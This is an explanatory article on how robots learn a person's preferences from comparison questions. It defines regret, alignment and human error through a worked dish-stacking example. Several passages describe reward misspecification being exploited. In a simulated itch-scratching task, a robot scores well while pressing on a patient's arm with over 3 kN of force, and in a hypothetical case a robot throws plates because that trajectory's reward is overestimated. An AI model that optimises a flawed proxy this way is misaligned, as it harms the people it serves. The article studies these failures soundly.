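# Robot Regret and Human Error When a Robot Learns Its Objective by Asking Questions

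## How does a robot learn what a person wants by asking questions?

Active preference-based reward learning is a method for teaching a robot how a person wants a task done. The robot shows the person two or more ways of doing the task and asks which is best. It uses the answer to revise its estimate of what the person cares about, then asks another question. After perhaps ten or twenty questions, it does the task in the way that scores highest under its estimate. Researchers have applied the method to robot arms, simulated cars and lower-body exoskeletons.

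A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a numerical score for how well it matches what the person wants. A robot with this rule can search for the behaviour with the highest score. Getting the right rule is hard because people want different things. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. Two people in the same house may disagree about how far the robot should stay from obstacles, how fast it should move, and whether it should take precautions in case it drops a plate. A manufacturer therefore cannot settle these matters in advance.

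### Why not write the reward down, or demonstrate the task?

Asking an expert to write the reward function often goes wrong, even on tiny problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 30 practitioners of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The practitioners wrote reward functions for a simulated agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a function whose best strategy departed significantly from what they had intended. For example, if a function rewards the agent at least as much for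 being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts judging how good each situation was on its own, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over a whole run.

Researchers working on self-driving cars usually set a car's objective by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with the researchers behind eight publications and reports that, in all eight cases, they wrote down a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

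Language models can now do some of this work, and their reward functions typically far outscore human-written ones on benchmarks, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). But a robot can score well and still behave alarmingly. In a simulation of scratching a patient's itch, a robot trained on a machine-written reward did well on the benchmark's own measure but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they wanted, in tasks that included insulin dosing and highway driving. The resulting function was often no closer to the target than one written without a description.

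The person could instead demonstrate the task, by guiding the robot's arm or driving the car, and the robot could infer a reward function from the demonstration. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, depends on demonstrations that come close to what the person wants. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why demonstrations may fall short of this. An arm with many joints is hard to operate, and even a person with full control may not demonstrate what they want. For example, earlier research suggests that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

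Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built a robotics version of learning from comparisons, in which a person is shown two motions and chooses the better one. They asked for comparisons because, they argued, people have difficulty demonstrating the motion of a many-jointed arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and also have difficulty assigning a numerical reward to a motion. Their system composed its own questions, and in a driving task it found the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose or compose their questions.

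*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered comparison questions with those of 12 others who corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was also lower for the questions, 17.4 against 24.2, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance, and most of it disappears when physical demand is left out. These figures support the claim that comparing takes less physical effort, but they give no good reason to think it takes less mental effort.

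Making many comparisons is exhausting. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, tested a procedure that needed 153 comparisons for complete coverage. Participants completed about 41 in the half hour allowed and reported severe fatigue.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin. A demonstration carries much more because, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, it records what the person did at every time step. A robot that learns from comparisons therefore has to choose its questions carefully, and "active" in the name of the method means that the robot selects them instead of drawing them at random. The selection rules differ considerably, but they all use the same underlying model of the person.

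### Trajectories, features and preference weights

A trajectory is one complete behaviour of the robot, defined as the sequence of states it passes through and the actions it takes. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. When Merker and colleagues had a simulated arm carry a mug of coffee, the features that mattered were the mug's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it stayed.

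The usual reward function is a weighted sum of the features. Write f(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, and θ for the preference weights, the numbers saying how much the person cares about each feature. Then

R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ), with ‖θ‖ = 1.

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A negative weight marks something the person wants less of. The condition ‖θ‖ = 1 fixes the length of θ, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. Some such condition is needed because doubling every weight leaves the person's ranking of trajectories unchanged, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) note in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. The ranking depends only on the direction of θ, which is how much the person cares about each feature relative to the others.

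This is a strong simplification in two ways. First, it assumes the robot already has the list of features and lacks only the weights. If noise isn't on the list, the robot can't learn that the person hates the clatter of plates, however many questions it asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relax this assumption by having language models draw up the features. Second, the sum is linear, so with height as the only feature, the best trajectory is always the lowest or the highest one available. To represent a person who prefers a height in between, the robot needs a different feature, such as the distance from that height.

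Take a robot arm that puts away dishes, a case adapted from Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*. The person wants the arm to carry the dishes close to the table, so that they will not break if they fall, and to set them down on top of the stack. Two features describe each trajectory: the height at which the arm carries the dishes, and the stacking error, which is how far from the stack they end up. Suppose that the arm can choose among three trajectories, with features in the order (height, stacking error):

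- A = (0, 2) stays at table level but misses the stack by a wide margin.
- B = (2, 0) goes high and stacks perfectly.
- C = (1, 0.5) is a compromise.

Suppose also that the robot considers only three candidates for the person's weights. If the weights are θ1 = (−1, 0), the person cares only about height. If they are θ2 = (0, −1), the person cares only about stacking. If they are θ3 = (−0.6, −0.8), the person cares about both, but slightly more about stacking. The true weights are θ3, but the robot does not know this.

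| Trajectory | Reward under θ1 | Reward under θ2 | Reward under θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 2) | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| B = (2, 0) | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| C = (1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The last entry, for instance, is (−0.6 × 1) + (−0.8 × 0.5) = −1.0. The rewards are all zero or negative because height and stacking error are both undesirable here, but only the differences between trajectories matter. The best trajectory is A under θ1, B under θ2 and C under θ3, so the robot would put away the dishes differently depending on which candidate it acted on.

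### How likely is each answer?

In a query, the robot shows a person two or more trajectories and asks which they prefer. Merker and colleagues showed computer renderings instead of a moving arm, because letting a real arm execute arbitrary trajectories is unsafe and a safety filter would have left only acceptable behaviour to compare.

To learn from an answer, the robot needs a choice model: the assumed probability of each answer, given the person's preference weights. The simplest assumption is that people always pick the option with the higher reward. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, assume error-free answers of this kind. Most work allows for mistakes and uses a logistic formula instead. For a query with two options, A and B,

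P(answer A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A, θ) − R(B, θ)])).

The chance of picking A grows with A's reward advantage over B. It is 0.5 when the two are equally good, about 0.73 when A is ahead by 1, and about 0.98 when A is ahead by 4. So people almost always answer easy questions correctly, but they are close to guessing when the options are nearly equal. With more than two options, the chance of picking each is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Statisticians call the two-option formula the Bradley–Terry model, and it is also a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

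For the query {A, B}, A's reward minus B's in the reward table is 2 under θ1, −2 under θ2 and −0.4 under θ3. The person therefore answers A with probability 0.881, 0.119 and 0.401 respectively.

A person with weights θ3 prefers B to A, yet the model predicts that they will answer A four times in ten. Whether this is realistic depends on the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably people pick the better option. Many versions of the formula multiply the reward difference by this number. The dish example sets it to 1. At 5, the same person would answer A only about 12% of the time, and at 0 they would be equally likely to give either answer. Neither fixing the length of θ nor knowing how the person ranks trajectories determines the coefficient. Measuring height in different units would also change the answer probabilities, unless the researcher rescaled the weights to match.

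Bıyık and colleagues cite support for the logistic model from neuroscience and psychology. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use it but warn that it can be limiting. The model is best treated as a convenient first approximation of how people answer.

### From an answer to a new belief

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the person's preference weights. In the dish example the belief is just three numbers, one for each candidate, and all three start at one third. After each answer the robot revises them by Bayes' rule:

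new belief in θ ∝ P(answer | query, θ) × old belief in θ.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies its old belief in each candidate by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This shifts its belief toward the candidates under which the answer was more likely.

Suppose that the robot shows A and B, and that the person answers B, as someone with weights θ3 should.

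| Candidate | Old belief | Chance of answer B | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 (height only) | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
| θ2 (stacking only) | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.55 |
| θ3 (both) | 0.333 | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.37 |

The products add up to 0.533. Dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to just under 1 because of rounding. One answer has nearly ruled out the possibility that the person cares only about height. It distinguishes less between θ2 and θ3, since B ranks above A under both.

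Because this update allows for mistakes, the robot can recover from a wrong answer. In the error-free version that Mirenzi and Admoni analyse, an answer removes every candidate that disagrees with it. Answer B would then remove θ1 and leave θ2 and θ3 at one half each, which is quicker progress. But if the person answered A by mistake, the error-free rule would permanently discard θ2 and θ3, including the true weights. Under the logistic model, the same mistake leaves θ3 with a belief of 0.29, which later answers can raise.

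A real robot cannot list every possible θ, because the weights vary continuously. Instead, it draws a large sample of candidates from its belief (Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000) and does the same arithmetic for each as in the table. The robot also doesn't have to start by treating every θ as equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues first use a few demonstrations to give the robot a rough idea of the weights, then refine it with queries.

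This setup has changed little since 2017. *APReL* (2021), a software library for the field, traces the linear reward and the question "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" back to Sadigh and colleagues. The 2026 studies by Merker and colleagues and by Mirenzi and Admoni still use the linear reward. Researchers who replace it often keep the choice model. For example, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the same logistic formula with a learned reward model in place of the weighted sum.

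In the dish example, one correct answer is not enough to teach the robot what the person wants. The most likely candidate is now θ2, and a robot that acted on it would choose B, carrying the dishes high above the table. The robot would also choose B if it averaged the three candidates, weighted by its new belief, but the person prefers C. The robot's regret is what the person loses when the robot acts on a wrong estimate of their preferences. Human error includes picking A over B through inattention, or assuming from the robot's questions that it has understood something it has not.

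## How is the robot's regret defined and measured?

Robot regret is the reward of the person's best trajectory minus the reward of the one the robot would choose, both scored by the person's true weights. Write θ* for the true weights, ξ* for the person's best trajectory and ξ̂ for the robot's choice. Then

regret = R(ξ*, θ*) − R(ξ̂, θ*).

In the dish example, the true weights are θ3, and the person's best trajectory is the compromise C, with a reward of −1.0. If the robot chooses B, its regret is −1.0 − (−1.2) = 0.2. Its regret is 0.6 if it chooses A and zero if it chooses C. Regret is never negative, since no trajectory has a higher reward than the best one. It is measured in the same units as reward, so a regret of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing that the worst available choice has a regret of 0.6.

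The formula is defined for a single choice by the robot. After a few queries, though, the robot's belief is spread over many candidate weights, and researchers differ on how to compute one number from that belief.

### Two ways to score a belief

Habibian and colleagues average the regret over the robot's belief:

belief-averaged regret = E[R(ξ*, θ*) − R(ξ_θ, θ*)], with θ drawn from the robot's belief.

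Here ξ_θ is the best trajectory under the candidate θ. The definition treats the robot as if it picked one candidate at random, in proportion to its belief, and acted on that candidate. Mirenzi and Admoni use the same definition. Before the robot asks any questions, the three candidates are equally likely and lead to A, B and C, so the belief-averaged regret is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.267. After the answer B, the beliefs in θ1 and θ2 are 0.075 and 0.551, and the regret falls to 0.075 × 0.6 + 0.551 × 0.2 = 0.155.

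A robot at work would seldom choose its objective by lottery. The algorithm of Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, averages the candidates and plans one trajectory for the average weights θ̄. With a linear reward, this is the trajectory with the highest expected reward under the robot's belief. Its regret is

R(ξ*, θ*) − R(ξ_θ̄, θ*).

Before the robot asks any questions, the average weights in the dish example are (−0.533, −0.6). They give C the highest score, so the robot chooses C and its regret is zero. After the person answers B, the average is (−0.299, −0.851), which gives B a score of −0.60 and C a score of −0.72. The robot switches to B, and its regret rises to 0.2.

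So one correct answer, correctly processed, lowers belief-averaged regret but raises the other kind, because the robot's first choice, C, was lucky. C is the best trajectory whenever the weight on height is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the weight on stacking error, and the person's true ratio is 0.75. Before the question, the robot considered its three candidates equally likely, and their average happened to have a ratio of 0.89, which is within that range. The answer then removed most of the robot's belief in θ1, the candidate that cares only about height, and the ratio dropped to 0.35, below the range. Belief-averaged regret fell because it had included the one-in-three chance of acting on θ1, the worst mistake, and the answer cut that chance to 0.075.

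The question was still a good one to ask, as the regrets under all three candidates show.

| Trajectory | Regret if the truth is θ1 | Regret if the truth is θ2 | Regret if the truth is θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A robot that asks nothing chooses C, and its regret averaged over the three possible people is 0.5. A robot that asks about A and B chooses whichever the person picks, and its average regret is 0.28. The question helps people with weights θ1 or θ2 a lot, but the person with weights θ3 is worse off. Regret can therefore rise in a single run while the robot learns, which is one reason to average results over many simulated users.

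The regret of the trajectory the robot would actually carry out is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to let it handle the dishes today. Belief-averaged regret is better for tracking progress, because it stays above zero as long as the robot gives weight to any candidate objective that would lead it to a worse trajectory.

### Ratios and ranges

Wilde and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and define the path error as

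path error = c(ξ̂, θ*) / c(ξ*, θ*) − 1.

For B in the dish example, this is 1.2 / 1.0 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the difference in cost only because the best cost is 1. A ratio has no units, so B would still be 20% worse than the best trajectory if every weight doubled. The difference would double, which is one more reason to fix the length of θ.

The ratio is undefined when the best cost is zero. If the person cared only about height, A would have a cost of zero, and calculating the path error of B would require dividing 2 by 0. A cost shared by all trajectories also distorts the ratio. If every trajectory used the same amount of electricity, and this added 10 units to the person's cost for each, the path error of B would shrink to 11.2 / 11 − 1, or about 0.02, even though B would still cost the person 0.2 units more than C.

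In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) review the measures in use and describe a version for rewards, called relative reward, which is the robot's reward divided by the best possible reward and should be close to 1. They note that the ratio must be inverted when rewards are negative and needs some normalisation when some rewards are positive and others negative.

Merker and colleagues avoid the zero problem by dividing by the range of rewards. They calculate their normalised reward on a test set of trajectories that the robot has not used in its queries, about 10,000 in their simulations. The robot ranks these by its average weights, and the researchers scale the mean true reward of its top 20 by the range of true rewards in the test set. Using 20 trajectories instead of one makes the score less sensitive to lucky or unlucky switches like the one between C and B.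 It also means that a robot with perfect weights scores slightly below the maximum, unless its top 20 are all equally good.

Normalising by the range makes a score depend on the worst trajectory in the test set. In the dish example, counting only the top trajectory, B scores 0.67 on a scale where the worst trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1. Adding one disastrous trajectory with a true reward of −10 raises B's score to 0.98, though neither B nor the person has changed. Normalised rewards from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their test sets contain equally bad trajectories.

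### Worst cases and running totals

Unlike the measures so far, worst-case regret doesn't require the true weights, so the robot can compute it while it is learning. A trajectory's worst-case regret is its largest regret under any candidate that is still possible. In the table of regrets, the worst case is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so C is the safest before the robot asks any questions. If people never made mistakes, the answer B would eliminate θ1. The worst cases would then be 2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, making B the safest.

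Under the logistic choice model, no answer ever eliminates a candidate completely, so the worst-case regret would never shrink. Wilde and colleagues therefore multiply the regret by the robot's belief in the candidates involved, and use the result to choose queries. This weighted regret no longer guarantees a limit on the actual regret, because a very large regret under an unlikely candidate can be weighted down to almost nothing.

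*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a related worst-case error to compare two kinds of answer, one where the person only picks a trajectory and one where they move a slider to show how strongly they prefer it. The paper proves that, for the same queries and error-free answers, the worst-case error is never larger with slider answers than with plain choices. A slider answer rules out every candidate that the plain choice would rule out, and usually more.

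Regret can be counted at the end or added up along the way. Research on duelling bandits, in which a program repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won, usually adds it up. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a 2018 survey, gives a common definition that averages the shortfall of the two options in each round and sums these averages over the rounds. *Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (2025) defines the regret of each query as twice the best possible value minus the sum of the two options' values. By that rule, asking about A and B adds 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 to the regret, whatever the person answers. Only a query that shows C twice adds no regret, but the robot learns nothing from the answer.

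Adding up regret over all the queries makes sense when the person has to physically experience every option, as when they walk in each gait that an exoskeleton proposes. When the robot shows computer renderings, a terrible trajectory does no harm beyond the time it takes to watch, and it may be just what the robot needs to show. Regret at the end of the queries is then the better measure, and most robotics studies report it for each number of queries.

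In Mirenzi and Admoni's study, participants took turns with a simulated co-teacher, so the final regret reflected the work of both. To measure the participant's contribution, they calculated the regret drop, which is the sum of the decreases in regret over the participant's own rounds only. The choice of measure affected their comparison of two ways for the robot to tell participants what it had learned. In one condition, its messages were designed to correct the participant's likely misconceptions, and in the other, it gave a plain summary of its belief. The tailored messages led to better final alignment than the summaries, but the difference in regret drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

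### Why nearly correct weights can produce the wrong behaviour

Alignment compares the weights themselves and leaves the behaviour out. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights θ̂ and the true ones:

alignment = θ̂ · θ* / (‖θ̂‖ ‖θ*‖).

The alignment is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Wilde and colleagues convert it into a weight error, (1 − alignment) / 2, which ranges from 0 to 1.

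Alignment has the same ambiguity as regret. The robot can average the candidate weights and compute the alignment of that average, or compute the alignment of each candidate and average the results. In the dish example, the two values differ, just as the two kinds of regret do.

| Measure | Before any question | After the answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-averaged regret | 0.267 | 0.155 |
| Regret of the trajectory chosen from the average weights | 0 | 0.2 |
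| Average alignment of the candidates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Alignment of the average weights | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Mirenzi and Admoni average over the candidates because a single well-aimed answer can leave the robot with a belief that is centred on the true weights but still very wide. The average weights would then align perfectly with the true weights, even though the robot was still very uncertain.

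Neither version reliably predicts how the robot will behave. Suppose one robot learns the weights (−0.8, −0.6) and another learns (−0.4, −0.917). Their alignments with the true weights (−0.6, −0.8) are 0.960 and 0.973. The first robot has the worse alignment but chooses C and has no regret, while the second chooses B and has a regret of 0.2. Regret depends on whether the error moves the weights across a boundary where the best trajectory changes. The nearest boundary is about 10 degrees from the true weights in one direction and about 19 degrees in the other.

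Such jumps are inevitable when there are only three trajectories to choose from, but they also occur when the robot can move freely. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car that shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. The weight errors spread evenly, but the path errors bunched around a few values because many different weights led to nearly the same driving. In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a robot that has to get round an obstacle takes the same tight path under a wide range of weights, until the weight on path length grows so large that the robot goes round the other side.

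A robot can therefore behave perfectly even when its learned weights are only roughly right. In the 2021 simulations by Wilde and colleagues, a harder version of the driving task had ten features. After 20 slider answers to queries chosen for information gain, the average alignment was only 0.86, but the relative reward had reached 1. A researcher who measured only alignment would have kept asking questions that could no longer improve the driving in that scenario.

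The opposite failure, high alignment with high regret, is more worrying. Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated a vehicle that trades off path length against jerky movement, for a user who cares equally about both. They compared two wrong estimates of the user's weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both had an alignment of 0.98, but the first had a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. When they moved the goal, the first had a regret of 0.17 and the second had none. Over random weights in three tasks, the correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45.

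They also prove that, for any alignment short of exactly 1, the regret can be arbitrarily large. This sounds worse than it usually is, because the proof puts no limit on how different two trajectories can be. With such a limit, a short argument gives a bound. Under its own weights, the robot rates its choice at least as highly as the person's best trajectory. All of its regret must therefore come from the gap between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the gap between the two trajectories. For weights of length 1,

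regret ≤ √(2 − 2 × alignment) × ‖f(ξ*) − f(ξ̂)‖.

In the dish example, the features of any two trajectories are at most 2.83 apart, so an alignment of 0.99 guarantees a regret of at most 0.40. If the arm could also carry the dishes a hundred times higher and miss the stack by a hundred times as much, the same alignment would only guarantee a regret of at most 40. High alignment is therefore much less reassuring when some of the available behaviours are extreme than when they are all fairly similar.

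### Which measure predicts behaviour in a new scenario?

Alignment has the advantage of depending only on the weights, so it is the same in every kitchen, while regret is specific to one task in one place. If low regret in training did not help predict regret elsewhere, alignment might be the better measure.

Wilde and colleagues tested this in 2020 with one driving scenario for training and five test scenarios, which they made by changing where the other car started. They generated 40 simulated users at random, with 200 estimates of each user's weights. For every estimate they computed the weight error, the path error in training and the path error in the test scenarios. Test path error had a correlation of 0.92 with training path error and 0.28 with weight error. In a version of the task with more features, the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. Weight error was informative only when it was very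 small. Estimates with an error below 0.01 produced the best trajectory in every test scenario, but learning rarely gets that close within a few queries.

In a third task, neither measure predicted anything. A mobile robot drove from a start to a goal through a building with 18 marked areas, and the user liked or disliked having robots in each one. Each feature was the distance the robot travelled through one area. These features are local, so a route through one end of the building gives no information about how the user feels about the other end. In the driving task, by contrast, speed and distance to the other car matter wherever the cars are.

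Three years later, Wilde and Alonso-Mora reported less encouraging results. They fixed one scenario as the training case, compared it with a set of test scenarios, and repeated this for 40 random draws of weights. The correlation between relative reward in training and in testing averaged 0.48 in the driving task, 0.44 for the vehicle that trades length against jerk, and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks. Individual correlations in the driving task ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. Part of the gap from the earlier 0.92 may come from the method, since the later study averaged many separate correlations, while the earlier one reports a single figure per task. Pooling many users can produce a high overall correlation even when the relationship is weak for some of them. The rank correlation for driving was higher, at 0.76, so training results were a better guide to which estimates would do well than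 to how well they would do.

Together, the two studies favour measuring regret over alignment, but they don't support measuring it in a single scenario. A robot that has learned to clear one table well should be tested on several others, preferably including some where previously neglected features matter. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also suggest deliberately searching for the test scenarios where the robot does worst.

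### When does a small error in the reward allow a large regret?

A researcher might compare the learned reward's scores with the true ones on a sample of trajectories, instead of comparing weights. This works for rewards of any form, including neural networks. Whether a small error guarantees low regret depends on where the error is.

Suppose the robot picks a trajectory that is worse than the person's best one. It must have scored its choice at least as high, so it overrated its choice, underrated the best trajectory, or did some of both. Therefore

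regret ≤ (error on the person's best trajectory) + (error on the robot's choice).

If the learned reward is within 0.1 of the truth on every trajectory, regret is at most 0.2. But researchers usually know only the average error over a sample, and an average can hide a large error on a rare trajectory. If each of the two trajectories in the formula makes up at least a share p of the sample, an average error of ε guarantees only that

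regret ≤ ε / p.

If the average error is 0.01 and a trajectory makes up one thousandth of the sample, regret is guaranteed to be at most 10. A low enough average error therefore ensures low regret only if the sample includes every trajectory that matters, and the more rarely any of them appears, the lower the error has to be.

Suppose that the arm can choose among 1,000 trajectories, and that the learned reward is exactly right for 999 of them. The best of these has a true reward of −1. In the last trajectory, the arm throws the plates on the floor, which has a true reward of −9 but a learned reward of +1. The average error is only 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, yet the robot will throw the plates, because that trajectory has the highest learned reward. The regret is −1 − (−9) = 8. Because the robot searches for the highest learned reward, it tends to choose trajectories whose reward is overestimated.

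A weighted sum of a few features is less prone to isolated errors, because a wrong weight shifts the score of every trajectory that has that feature. Such errors return when a feature hardly varies in the queries. If no query includes a broken plate, the robot can't learn from the answers how much the person minds breakages.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports failures of this sort in experiments. It notes that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that they trained alongside it. Some rewards pass this test but fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. How badly they fail can depend on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories in its training data. These failures probably occur because the first policy's behaviour kept supplying comparisons where they were needed,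 while a new policy reaches situations the data never covered.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a certain point often lowers the true reward. The paper proposes stopping the optimisation early and derives bounds on the regret of doing so. This finding matters for interpreting robotics results because a robot that picks from a fixed set of trajectories has limited room to exploit errors in its reward. The same robot could find much worse trajectories if it had a powerful planner and could move freely.

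### Measuring regret when nobody knows the true weights

Calculating regret requires the true weights, which the robot is trying to learn. In simulations, researchers make up these weights, usually by drawing them at random. Wilde and colleagues note that this can produce irrational users, such as a passenger who wants the car not to follow the road. Average regret over simulated users can therefore include users whose preferences no real person would have.

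Measuring regret also requires a good planner, since the formula uses the best trajectory under given weights. The solver in the driving experiments sometimes returned poor trajectories, so Wilde and colleagues compared each one with a stored set and kept whichever was better. Without such checks, a planning failure looks like a learning failure. If the planner fails on the true weights, the measured regret can even be negative.

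Comparing reward functions directly avoids relying on a planner. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure whether the learned and true rewards rank trajectories alike or predict the same answers. They also use EPIC, a distance designed to ignore reward differences that cannot change the best policy. But these comparisons still require a true reward, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can write one down.

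One way to measure regret in studies with real people is to assign the goal. Merker and colleagues told participants how the arm should carry the mug and showed them three trajectories that scored well under the chosen weights. Mirenzi and Admoni showed participants a picture of the correct table setting. The researchers can then calculate regret exactly, but only under their own weights. An instruction to stay away from the laptop and close to the table does not specify how to trade one off against the other, so some of the measured regret may come from participants who understood the task differently. Studies that assign goals also don't capture the difficulty people may have in working out what they want.

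The other way is to let people keep their own preferences and measure something observable instead of regret. Habibian and colleagues played back the trajectory the robot had learned and asked ten participants to rate how well it matched what they wanted. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how closely a person's preferences agree with those a reward function implies, which also doesn't require true weights. Wilde and colleagues (2021) used ratings too, and also asked each participant ten extra random queries. They calculated the log-likelihood of the extra answers, which is the logarithm of the probability the robot's belief had assigned to them. A higher value means better predictions, but it can't be converted into an amount of lost reward. It also depends on how noisy the model assumes people to be, because a wrong prediction lowers the log-likelihood only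 slightly when the model expects erratic answers.

These substitutes can disagree as much as the definitions of regret do. In that study, a robot that learned from sliders predicted people's answers significantly better than one that learned from plain choices with an "about equal" option. But when participants watched the trajectories the two robots had learned, their ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the drink-serving task may have been too simple to reveal a difference between the methods, which would fit their simulations, where quite different weights led to equally good behaviour. The experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, could also have been too small to detect a modest difference in ratings.

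## What counts as human error, and how is it measured?

A person who teaches a robot by answering its questions can make two kinds of error. Answer error is choosing the option that scores lower by the person's own preferences. Understanding error is the gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Habibian and colleagues plot understanding error under the label "Human Error", so a falling curve in their plots means that people have a better idea of what the robot has learned, not that they answer more accurately.

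A person can make either error without making the other. Someone who answers every question correctly can still wrongly think the robot is confused about where to stack the dishes. It is also possible to misjudge several close comparisons and still have an accurate idea of what the robot has learned from them.

### How often does the choice model expect a wrong answer?

If the better of two options is ahead by a reward of Δ, the logistic choice model gives

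P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)).

For the person with weights θ3 in the dish example, B beats A by 0.4, C beats A by 0.6 and C beats B by 0.2. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the model's predicted rate of wrong answers is therefore 40% for the query {A, B}, 35% for {A, C} and 45% for {B, C}.

Counting wrong answers gives every mistake the same weight, although mistakes differ in size. The model's most frequent mistake, choosing B over C, is also its smallest.

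Under this formula, nobody is wrong more than half the time, because errors come only from random noise, which at worst makes the answer a coin toss. Real mistakes can be more systematic. Merker and colleagues point out that people can attend to only so much at once, and give each feature its own rationality coefficient in each query. A coefficient of zero means the person ignores the feature. Suppose the person with weights θ3 watches A and B but notices only the height. They compare a reward of 0 for A with −1.2 for B and choose A, the wrong answer, 77% of the time.

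To reduce such errors, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about and ask people to focus on it. Their 12 participants found these queries easier, and the robot learned the assigned reward better. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. If the person with weights θ3 is told to focus on height, A correctly answers the robot's request but is wrong by their overall preferences, so a researcher has to decide which standard to use when counting errors.

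### Why is "I don't know" not an error?

Many studies let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues call the extra option "About Equal", and Habibian and colleagues call it "I don't know". Both use the same formula, which has a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can reliably notice:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

P(I don't know) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(choose A) × P(choose B).

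The chance of choosing B is the first line with A and B swapped. With δ = 0, the extra option disappears and the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic model. With a positive δ, the better option must be ahead by δ for people to choose it half the time. Both groups set δ to 1 in their simulations, although Bıyık and colleagues also derive a version in which the robot treats δ as unknown and different for each user.

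With δ = 1, the person with weights θ3 would answer as follows.

| Query | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| {A, C} | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| {B, C} | 31% | 23% | 46% |

Letting people decline to choose halves the wrong answers to {A, B}, from 40% to 20%, but mostly because many people no longer pick a trajectory. Among those who still do, 36% pick the wrong one, only slightly less than the original 40%. Studies therefore need to report the number of people who declined to choose alongside the wrong answers, as Bıyık and colleagues do when they compare ways of selecting queries.

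A person who says "I don't know" makes no false claim about which trajectory is better, and the answer can help the robot more than a correct choice. When the robot asks about trajectories A and B, "I don't know" raises its belief in the true weights θ3 from 0.33 to 0.50, while the correct answer, B, lowers it to 0.31. People with weights θ1 or θ2 would see a large difference between A and B and would seldom say "I don't know", so that answer is evidence for θ3.

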